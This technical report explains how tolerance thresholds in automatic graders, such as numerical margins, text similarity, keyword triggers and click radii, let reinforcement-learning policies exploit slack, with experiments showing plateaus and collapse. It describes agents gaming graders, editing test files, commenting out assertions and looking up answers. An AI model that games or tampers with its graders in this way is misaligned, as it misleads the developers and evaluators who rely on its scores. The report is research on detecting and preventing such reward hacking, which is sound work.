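# Tolerance Thresholds in Automatic Graders and How Trained Agents Exploit Them

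## What a grader's tolerance is and why training puts it under pressure

An automatic grader is a program, or a second AI model, that scores an AI system's output without human review. Papers also call it a verifier or a checker. Many graders accept answers that are only close to right, such as a mouse click a few pixels off the button, a number within 5% of the reference, a text that mostly matches, or a program that passes most of its tests. A grader's tolerance is how far an output may differ from the reference and still earn credit. Developers use graders both to measure finished models and to train new ones, and a tolerance that is harmless in measurement can do a lot of harm in training.

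### Agents, graders and learning from verdicts

An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to run code, click through a website or search documents. Each result feeds into its next action. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, describe a training task as a prompt plus a grader. In one of their examples, the agent has to build a pivot table in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In another, the agent works in a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, and the grader checks the growth rates the agent returns.

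Reinforcement learning turns such scores into changes in the model. The model in training is the policy, a rule that produces each possible output with a certain probability. The training program samples several attempts at the same task, known as rollouts, and the grader gives each one a reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the better-scoring rollouts more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the size of the push on rollout $i$ depends on its advantage:

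$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of all the rollouts in its group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The advantage depends only on how a rollout's reward compares with the others in its group. If all the rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, whether the answers were all correct or all wrong.

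Many graders give only a 1 or a 0. For these, Mroueh (2025) reduced the advantage formula to two values in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. When the grader accepts a share $p$ of the rollouts, each accepted rollout has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each rejected one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The update therefore reinforces each accepted rollout more strongly when fewer are accepted.

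### Why graders have tolerances

The strictest rule compares output and reference character by character, so it rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". This is a false negative, a correct output that the grader rejects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a case from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, where the reference answer was 96.124991… and the grader marked 96.12 as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after repairs to the benchmark, but these also addressed ambiguous task descriptions and a restrictive setup around the model, so rounding explains only part of the increase.

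Rule-based graders often reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but accept only 86 to 93% of correct ones on average, and only 35 to 58% on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) traced most of the false negatives it examined to ordinary language in the answer or the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points to units, among other causes, because a plain string rule treats "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers.

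The other reason is that a policy learns slowly from rare rewards. Suppose a policy gets a task exactly right 1% of the time and training samples rollouts in groups of eight. Only about 8% of the groups will contain a success, and the rest will produce no update. If the policy comes close another 20% of the time, also accepting those attempts raises the share of groups with a usable signal to about 85%. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, for the same reason.

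Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic has also leaned towards leniency. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is retiring, tells developers to produce a smooth score rather than a pass/fail result. Anthropic recommends partial credit for outputs that meet only some of the requirements, such as when a support agent identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. In the same documents, both companies warn about loopholes.

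### What a tolerance lets through

With most tolerances, the grader measures the difference between the output and a reference, and accepts the output if the difference is below a limit. The tolerance is there to let through right answers in another form, but it may also let through outputs that the real task would reject, which are called slack. The amount of slack depends on the task as much as on the limit. For example, a click ten pixels off the center of a wide button still hits the button, but the same error on a small toolbar icon may open the icon beside it.

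A near miss is a wrong output that is close to the reference by the grader's measure. A near miss that falls within the tolerance is a false positive, which is any wrong output that the grader accepts. False positives can also have other causes, such as a wrong entry in the answer key. The true reward is the score that the designer intends and that a perfect grader would give.

Four kinds of rule account for most of the known trouble:

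| Rule | The grader accepts when | An example of slack |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | the click lands within a set number of pixels of the target | a click on the neighboring icon |
| Numerical error | the number lies within a set margin of the reference | 104 for 100, where the task was to count something |
| Text similarity | a similarity score reaches a threshold | the name of a different person, spelled almost the same |
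| Share of tests passed | the program passes enough tests, or earns credit for each one | a sorting program that passes nine tests of ten and crashes on an empty list |

OpenAI's documentation gives a small example of the text rule, in which a model has to return a name and an email address. The email must match exactly, but the name needs only a similarity of 0.9, because "we tolerate some misspellings on the name". A common way to compute similarity is to double the number of matching characters and divide by the combined length of the two strings. "Jon Doe" then scores 14/15, or 0.93, against "John Doe", and passes. This is a harmless typo unless the customer list also has a Jon Doe, in which case the tolerance is slack, because the name check would accept the wrong customer.

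### One task, eight rollouts

In an example group of eight rollouts, one is exactly right, three are near misses and four are plainly wrong. A strict rule accepts only the exact answer, so the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The exact answer gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or +2.65, and every other rollout gets −0.38. A lenient rule that also accepts the near misses raises both the mean and the standard deviation to 0.5.

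| Output | Rollouts | Advantage, strict rule | Advantage, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | +2.65 | +1 |
| Near miss | 3 | −0.38 | +1 |
| Plainly wrong | 4 | −0.38 | −1 |

(The figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight, as *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, does. Dividing by seven shrinks them slightly and changes none of the signs.)

The strict rule discards information by giving near misses and plainly wrong answers the same −0.38. The lenient rule pushes plainly wrong answers down harder, but it treats near misses the same as the exact answer, so three quarters of the upward push goes to near misses, which are still wrong. Giving near misses half credit is a compromise. The exact answer gets +1.98, each near miss +0.54 and each plainly wrong answer −0.90. This restores the right order, but near misses still become more likely.

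If a fifth plainly wrong answer replaces the exact one, all eight advantages are zero under the strict rule. The lenient rule gives each near miss an advantage of +1.29, which moves the policy closer to the exact answer. This is the best case for a tolerance, but once the policy's answers are within the tolerance, nothing in the rule moves them on to the exact answer.

### Slack, tampering and honest error

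A wrong answer with a full score in a training log may have one of several explanations, and the fix depends on which one applies. People who find such an answer tend to call it cheating.

Using slack means producing outputs that fall within the grader's tolerance but fail the task, while the grader works as designed. For example, one task in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, is to compute the layout of web pages, where the value "display: block" is correct for most elements. If the grader gave credit for each correct value, a program that printed "display: block" every time would score highly. The grader therefore credits an element only if all its layout values are right.

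Tampering means interfering with the process that computes the reward, for instance by editing the test files or overwriting the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguished this "reward tampering" from "reward gaming", which is exploiting a badly specified reward. It called the cases of tampering known at the time "somewhat contrived", and gave the example of a bug in Super Mario World that would in theory let an agent program itself a higher score. With coding agents, tampering has become a practical problem. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists edits to test files among the failures its developers ran into, and defends against them by withholding the tests until grading and reverting any changes to them. Tampering and loose tolerances need separate fixes, since a tighter tolerance doesn't stop an agent from editing the tests and file permissions don't remove slack.

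An honest error is a wrong answer that falls inside the tolerance and that the policy would have given under any grader. For example, a model might misread a chart, report 98 when the value is 100, and pass a 5% rule. It is impossible to tell from that one output whether the error is honest or a use of slack. The policy is using slack if wrong but accepted answers become more common because training rewards them.

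An honest error can therefore turn into an exploit with no change in the output itself. The three near misses in the example above were honest errors when the policy sampled them. The lenient rule gave them +1, the update made them more likely, and after enough updates the policy produces them routinely. This can happen without the policy representing the grader, let alone planning to fool it.

Definitions differ on whether exploiting a grader requires intent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls any accepted wrong response a "hack", whatever produced it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pass without a real solution an "unearned pass", and reserves "violation" for cases with evidence of a mechanism, of intent and of relevance to the grade. Intent is hard to infer from a log. When two of that paper's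 authors independently labeled 39 passes, they agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 cases, but agreed in only 31 once they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes. Measurement can leave the model's intent aside, since a background page from NIST, the US standards institute, says that what matters is whether the evaluator's intent was violated, not what the model intended.

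Hamin and Edelman of NIST also sort the cases differently. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, they use "grader gaming" to include commenting out assertion checks, which this report calls tampering. Their other category, "solution contamination", covers agents that look up the answer. A copied answer is usually exactly right, so it passes at any tolerance.

### Why a tolerance that is safe for measuring can fail in training

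Suppose a finished model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and passes another 2% only because of the grader's tolerance. The grader reports 62%. The tolerance is fine for most purposes, because the error is small, stays about the same from run to run, and can be estimated by reading a sample of the transcripts.

In training, the 2% is only a starting value. Moya and colleagues write the quantity that training maximizes, the probability of acceptance, as $p = p_G + p_H$, where $p_G$ is the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ is the probability of a wrong response that the grader accepts. Because the reward depends only on the sum, a policy that goes from 60% correct and 2% wrong but accepted to 50% correct and 30% wrong but accepted improves its score from 62% to 80%. Mroueh proved, in an idealized setting, that GRPO raises the success rate above that of the starting model. Gupta and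 Joshi point out that the proof holds for any 0/1 reward, and that "success" means whatever the grader accepts.

Training also samples far more outputs than an evaluation does. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, or about nine million outputs in a single pass. A kind of false positive that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would probably never appear in a benchmark run of 500 tasks, but it would appear about 900 times in nine million outputs. If one of these false positives is the only accepted output in its group of 64, it receives an advantage of +7.9, the same as a lone correct answer would.

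This search is dangerous because a tolerance repeats its errors. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of what the response looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response. Distance from the reference is such a property, so a policy can learn to land 4% away and the grader will accept the result every time, whereas it cannot learn to trigger a random error. A systematic false positive that the policy can come to produce, on purpose or by drift, is an exploitable false positive.

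*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, provides an example of a grader moving from evaluation to training. Its developers used the benchmark's grader, which relies on a language model for its softer checks, as a training reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its answers, which overwhelmed the language model and produced false positives. The developers stopped this by adding a style check.

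The outcome is not always so bad. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky code tests inflated the training reward, but the false positives did not multiply over 800 steps. Either outcome would have been hard to predict from an audit before training, because an audit measures the grader on a fixed set of outputs and the policy soon produces different ones.

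## How a tolerance changes what a model learns

Even if a grader makes many random errors, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some correct ones, the policy usually still improves, but more slowly. The errors caused by a tolerance are more dangerous because they are repeatable. Some policies trained with a tolerance stopped improving at a much lower accuracy than they reached with an exact grader, and others got worse.

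### Random errors

Suppose a grader accepts a share $a$ of the correct outputs and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and nothing else about an output affects the verdict. The share $f$ is the false positive rate. Let the true reward $r^*$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A correct output then earns $a$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$, which fits in one formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f + (a - f)\,r^* = f + J\,r^*$$

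$J = a - f$ is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

GRPO compares each reward with the mean of its group. If a share $s$ of the rollouts is correct, that mean is $f + Js$ on average. Subtracting it removes $f$ and leaves correct rollouts an average of $J(1-s)$ above the mean and wrong ones $Js$ below it. For example, if a grader accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.7. If the policy is right a quarter of the time, correct rollouts average 0.525 above the mean and wrong ones 0.175 below it. With a perfect grader, the figures would be 0.75 and 0.25. The grader's errors make both differences smaller but don't change their signs.

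GRPO also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts is $J/\sigma$. From this, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of correct outputs changes over training time $t$. In the simplest case, with one type of correct output and one type of wrong output, it follows

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,s^2(1-s)^2$$

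where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. J is the only factor on the right that can be negative, so its sign decides the outcome. When J is above zero, correct outputs take over. At zero the policy drifts without direction, and below zero wrong outputs take over and accuracy collapses. As long as J is positive, the theory predicts that errors affect only the speed of learning, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. One common addition to training changes this prediction. A KL penalty, which holds the policy close to a reference model, makes accuracy settle at an intermediate level that depends on J.

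Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and randomly flipped them at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
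| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at the point the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy graders would eventually bring the model to 20.8%, and Rad and colleagues draw no conclusion about this.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3, possibly because $\sigma$ was larger. The formula divides J by $\sigma$, so a larger $\sigma$ gives a weaker push. At the start of training, the grader that accepts 70% of wrong programs accepts about 74% of all programs, so $\sigma$ is 0.44. The grader that rejects 70% of correct programs accepts only about 4% of all programs, so $\sigma$ is 0.19.

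Policies can sometimes learn from much worse graders. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee that a policy will learn, even when the errors are random.

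### Why a tolerance breaks this analysis

Rad and colleagues kept the error rates fixed in their experiments. With a tolerance, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that happen to fall inside the tolerance, so it depends on the policy as much as on the grader. It changes whenever the policy's mistakes change:

| Stage of training | Correct | Near miss | Far off | False positive rate | J |
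|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 8% | 72% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Late | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Both rows of this invented example use the same grader. Someone who measured it before training would find a J of 0.9 and expect learning to be nearly undisturbed.

The average also combines two kinds of wrong answers that the grader treats differently. The grader separates correct answers from far-off ones perfectly (J = 1) but can't separate correct answers from near misses at all (J = 0). Training therefore removes far-off answers quickly but doesn't push the model to prefer correct answers over near misses.

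A tolerance can also make accuracy collapse in cases where the theory for random errors rules this out. In experiments, this happened with some graders that accept every correct answer. For such a grader, $a$ is 1 and J is $1 - f$, which is never negative, so under the theory it could slow or stop learning but could not make accuracy collapse.

Moya and colleagues worked out when false positives crowd out correct answers, for a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer. Let $q$ be the share of false positives among the accepted outputs. Let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the changes to the model's weights that most increase the log-probability of correct outputs, false positives and rejected outputs respectively. Then $q$ grows exactly when

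$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + q\,\lVert v_H - v_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor false positives over correct outputs. If those changes instead favor correct outputs over false positives, the first term is negative and can outweigh the second. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so false positives that are already common tend to become more common.

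In simulations with a simple policy, the result depended on what share of the accepted outputs were false positives at the start. At 10%, accuracy kept rising. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a grader that read only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint made the false positive unusually easy to find, so this is close to a worst case.

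### Delay, plateau and collapse

The most direct evidence on numerical tolerances comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. These sums have exact answers, so they always knew the true reward and could introduce one error at a time into the grader. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, each with 64 new sums and four rollouts per sum. With an exact grader, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9.

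Their tolerance accepted any answer whose relative error (the distance from the true answer divided by the size of the true answer) was below a threshold. They tried thresholds of 10% and 100%. Other graders flipped verdicts at random, rejected correct answers in a common format, or accepted any output containing a certain word. The table gives the share of new sums that the trained models got right at the first attempt. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo got 16.2%.

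| Grader | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
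| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of a run with an exact grader but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then settles at a lower level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes to almost nothing. A delay can be hard to tell from a plateau in a run of fixed length. OLMo, for example, still trailed by more than 13 points after training with a grader that rejected half of its correct answers.

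With the tolerance, the grader's false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and true accuracy stalled. The 10% tolerance left Qwen's true accuracy 16 points lower and OLMo's 39 points lower, while accepting half of all wrong answers at random left them 3 and 6 points lower. Making the tolerance ten times as wide lowered accuracy by only another two to four points, probably because almost all of the policy's answers soon fell within either limit, and it then had nothing more to learn from the grader.

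False negatives did less damage, even in an extreme test where the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, because they still had to get the sum right to earn a reward.

### How a plateau forms

At the start of training, most of the policy's answers are far off. At this stage, rewarding near misses as well as exact answers in arithmetic raises true accuracy, because lining up digits and keeping track of signs helps the policy get close and also helps it get the exact answer.

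Soon most of the remaining mistakes are near misses. The grader now accepts nearly every rollout, and groups with mixed verdicts become rare. If the grader accepts a share $p$ of the rollouts, a group of $G$ rollouts all get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, a formula that *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses to find tasks that waste training effort. For groups of four it gives these figures:

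| Rollouts accepted | Groups with no learning signal |
|---|---|
| 20% | 41% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% |

Most of the groups that still produce an update at 99% contain three accepted rollouts and one rejected one. Each accepted rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and the rejected one has −1.73. The update pushes the policy away from the far-off answer, but exact answers and near misses get the same +0.58.

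Once all the rollouts fall inside the tolerance, the reward no longer changes the policy. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on GRPO training, proves that only a KL penalty can still change it, if the training uses one. More training steps don't help, because they add more groups in which every rollout scores 1. In the Qwen run with the 10% tolerance, accuracy stopped rising at about 69%, so almost a third of the answers were wrong, and the grader accepted nearly all of those.

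The model also did worse when given several attempts. After training with the 10% tolerance, OLMo solved 70.4% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, down from 75.8% before training. Training with an exact grader raised this to 96.2%. Accuracy can also fall after a plateau. With Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, it held until around step 200 and then began to fall slightly as near misses became more common.

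Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied a related tolerance in a much simpler setting. Their model is a one-layer network that makes $T$ yes/no decisions in a row and earns a reward if at least $n$ of them are correct. Early in training, accuracy climbs faster than under the all-correct rule by a factor of $\binom{T-1}{n-1}$, which is 36 for ten decisions and a threshold of eight. Later in training, error falls more slowly under the looser rule. After training time $\xi$, the error is proportional to $\sqrt{\log \xi / \xi}$ under the all-correct rule and to $(\log \xi)^{-1/(T-n)}$ under the looser one. Halving the error therefore takes somewhat more than four times the training under the all-correct rule, but with a threshold of eight out of ten it requires raising the training time to the fourth power, for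 example from a thousand units to a trillion. These results assume a constant learning rate and no limit on the size of the weights.

The speed of early learning matters in practice. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on medical calculations. With a threshold of 0.001, rewards were so rare that the policy barely changed, while very loose thresholds made training unstable.

### Tolerances on one side of the answer

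Egashira and colleagues also cut the tolerance in half and placed it entirely above or entirely below the true answer. This grader accepts fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, so its false positive rate is lower at the start of training. The results were still worse, especially for OLMo, and accuracy could collapse where it had only plateaued with the symmetric tolerance. The false positive rate again rose to nearly 1.

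Suppose a policy's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the true value. Training can shift the center of the curve, and it favors the position where the grader accepts the most answers.

| Center of the policy's answers | Accepted by a tolerance of ±10% | Accepted by a tolerance of 0 to +10% |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 95% | 48% |
| 5% too high | 84% | 68% |

The symmetric tolerance rewards a policy for centering its answers on the true value, even though it doesn't reward precision. With the one-sided tolerance, the true value lies on the edge of the accepted range, so half the answers of a policy centered there fall outside it. Centering its answers 5% too high raises the policy's reward and makes exact answers rarer. Egashira and colleagues also suggest that the cause is a systematic push towards answers that are too high or too low. Real arithmetic mistakes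 don't follow a bell curve, however, and a policy that already calculates exactly gains no reward by shifting its answers, so the danger is greatest while the policy is still imprecise.

A symmetric tolerance does not always prevent collapse. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Its accuracy collapsed at every symmetric threshold they tried except the smallest, 0.01%, where it stayed flat. They think the likely reason is that the model could already give nearly correct answers, so rewarding these taught it little. That explains why accuracy didn't improve better than it explains why accuracy fell. The model may also have drifted from exact answers to near ones, since each sum has only one exact answer and a great many near ones.

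### "Certainly" and "python"

The two keyword graders had the same flaw but very different results. Under the "Certainly" rule, the models learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Under the "python" rule, they learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result. One output gave −33.0534 for a sum that equals 79.637. At the start of training, an ordinary attempt earned a reward about one time in five, while an output containing "python" earned one every time. The updates therefore favored the code-like style, in which the models were bad at arithmetic.

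Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the feature that makes the grader accept an output. They compute each rollout's advantage $A^*$ from the true reward and average it over the set $S$ of rollouts that contain the trigger:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A^*_i$$

For example, in a group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, each correct rollout has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.58 if it appears in one correct and one wrong rollout, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong ones.

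The second predictor is how often the trigger appears before training. To test both predictors, Egashira and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, using a grader that accepted any output containing that phrase. The four examples below show the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
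| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

Phrases that went along with correct work led to plateaus, even when they were rare at first, because the policy picked them up while it was learning to add. Phrases that went along with bad work caused collapse if they were common. For example, the model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and never answering. Rare phrases that went along with bad work usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them. Initial frequency also explains why the "python" rule did no harm to the instruction-tuned model, which never wrote the word during training.

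The grader also has to reward a trigger reliably for models to exploit it. When the grader accepted wrong "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models ignored the trigger. The plateaus under the numerical tolerance were also milder when the grader only sometimes accepted near misses.

Conditional advantage is less useful for predicting the effect of a numerical tolerance. All the correct answers lie inside the tolerance, so the average true advantage of the accepted answers can't be negative, whether the tolerance is symmetric or one-sided. By this measure, both kinds should lead to a plateau at worst. The measure therefore misses the harm from a one-sided tolerance, which depends on where the accepted errors lie relative to the truth.

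### Evidence from other graders

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grading error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies. Exploitable false positives lead to plateaus or collapse, while errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

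The review includes cases where training collapsed even though nobody had deliberately broken the grader. One language-model grader tended to accept answers that opened with a typical reasoning phrase, and the policy trained on its verdicts began 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:". With another grader, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The outcome also depends on the policy, because some models never find a grader error that others exploit.

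Gupta and Joshi's survey is not fully independent support for the experiments on sums, since they took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues. The evidence they reviewed is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies of graders for agents, so the evidence on those graders is limited to individual reports such as the one from Gaia2. They also point out that no theory like that of Rad and colleagues exists for exploitable errors. Moya and colleagues' analysis fills part of that gap but leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

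The experiments by Egashira and colleagues were limited to grading errors they wrote themselves and a single arithmetic task, where getting close and being right take much the same skill. Most of their models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, although a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse. Naturally occurring errors can be milder, as with the leaky code tests described earlier from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026).

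## Tolerance for click positions

Screen agents operate a phone or computer by reading screenshots and outputting actions, such as a tap at a pair of coordinates. To tap the right place, an agent must locate the element that an instruction refers to, which researchers call grounding. A tap works anywhere on a button, so a grader has to accept a range of points. But one common tolerance is so wide that, on a phone, a tap on the wrong switch can be graded as correct.

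A grader's check depends on the data it has about the target. If it has the target's bounding box, the rectangle around the element, it can test whether the tap lies inside the box. If it only has a record of where a person tapped, it can accept any tap within some radius of that point. Some agents answer with a box instead of a point, and the grader can then measure how much that box overlaps the true one.

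A grader that checks whether a click lands inside the element's bounding box accepts few clicks that would miss the element, as long as the box is accurate and all of it responds to taps. A grader that accepts any click within a set radius of a target point also accepts misses wherever that radius extends beyond the element.

### The origin of the 14% rule

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced 715,142 recordings of people carrying out tasks on emulated Android phones, along with a grader that compares an agent's action at each step with the recorded one. Two taps match if they lie within "14% screen distance" of each other or if both fall inside the same detected box, which the grader first enlarges to 240% of its original size.

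There were good reasons to be lenient. The recordings contain no reliable list of the elements on the screen, so the boxes come from text recognition and an icon detector, which miss some elements. In a third of the episodes in the standard test set, at least one tap lay on no detected element. A correct tap can also be far from the recorded one when both are on the same wide button. People also miss their targets slightly. *Tell Me What's Next* (2024), which also used these recordings, handled taps just outside the true box by enlarging the boxes in small steps until one contained the tap. If that failed, it drew a square of 65 by 65 pixels around the tap.

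The 240% could apply to the box's width and height, making its area 5.8 times the original, or to its area, making each side only 55% longer.

Rawles and colleagues intended the grader for measurement, as a cheap and repeatable substitute for human judges that came "at the expense of accuracy". They had people check one agent on about 87 episodes from each of four test splits and found the automatic scores a reasonable approximation of the human judgments. The automatic score for whole episodes was too low, though, because the grader rejects valid alternatives, such as pressing an app's own back button instead of the one in the navigation bar.

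This check is better evidence for the overall score than for the 14%. False negatives from alternative routes lower the score and false positives from loose taps raise it, so the two can offset each other. They wouldn't cancel in training, because a policy could learn to produce the false positives while the grader kept rejecting the valid alternatives.

Other researchers soon adopted the rule. *You Only Look at Screens* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) used it to score an agent on the same recordings. *SpiritSight Agent* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied both the 14% and the 240% figures to two other phone benchmarks, AMEX and GUI-Odyssey, but used the in-box test for ScreenSpot, a grounding benchmark. The agent's ScreenSpot scores therefore aren't comparable with its scores on the other two, because the in-box test is stricter.

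### What the 14% is a percentage of

"Screen distance" doesn't say which length the percentage refers to, and later papers differ. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, scale both coordinates to run from 0 to 1,000 and set the limit at 140. For a recorded tap at $(x, y)$ and a predicted one at $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$, the test is

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\hat{x})^2 + (y-\hat{y})^2} \le 140$$

In these normalized coordinates, one unit is a thousandth of the screen's width horizontally and a thousandth of its height vertically, so the formula's circular accepted region becomes a tall ellipse on a phone. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 14% of the screen's width, which gives a true circle. The 14% could also be read as a share of the screen's diagonal.

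In normalized coordinates, the accepted region covers $\pi \times 0.14^2$, or 6.2%, of the screen. The table gives figures for a 1080 by 2400 pixel phone and a target far enough from the edges that the whole region fits on the screen. The last column compares the region with a standard Android switch, which measures about 137 by 84 pixels on such a phone at a common screen density.

| Limit | Reach from the recorded tap | Share of the screen | Area compared with a switch |
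|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, normalized | 151 pixels sideways, 336 up or down | 6.2% | 14 times |
| 14% of the width | 151 pixels in every direction | 2.8% | 6 times |
| 14% of the diagonal | 368 pixels in every direction | 16.5% | 37 times |
| 4%, normalized | 43 pixels sideways, 96 up or down | 0.5% | 1.1 times |

The choice of length can decide whether the grader accepts a tap on the wrong element. Suppose a settings page has two of these switches one above the other, with their centers 190 pixels apart, and the recorded tap is in the center of the upper one. A tap in the center of the lower switch passes under the normalized and diagonal rules but fails if the limit is 14% of the width. The same tap may therefore count as correct in one paper and wrong in another, even though both report accuracy "within 14%".

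### Why the study of toggles cut the limit to 4%

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark for toggles, which are switches, checkboxes and other controls with two states. It contains 81,836 instructions, of which they kept 8,184 for testing. Half of them ask the agent to change a toggle's state. The other half ask for the state the toggle is already in, so the agent should leave it alone and report the task as done.

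They judged the usual 14% tolerance "overly permissive" for toggles, because a tap that far off may not operate the toggle. They instead accepted a tap if it fell inside the toggle's box or within 4% of the recorded point, which lowered the limit from 140 to 40 in their coordinates. They kept the 14% for general phone tasks, which they said tolerate larger deviations.

Under the tighter rule, GPT-5 tapped the right place in only 15.3% of the cases where a toggle had to change, though it tapped somewhere in 91.9%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 6.6% and 97.0%. A loose limit can count such misses as correct, but these figures don't show how many of the misplaced taps the 14% limit would have accepted.

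Even a 4% tolerance accepts some clicks that miss the target. In the example of the two switches, it accepts clicks up to 96 pixels above or below the switch's center, although the switch ends 42 pixels from that center. It still rejects clicks on the lower switch, whose nearest edge is 148 pixels away from the same point.

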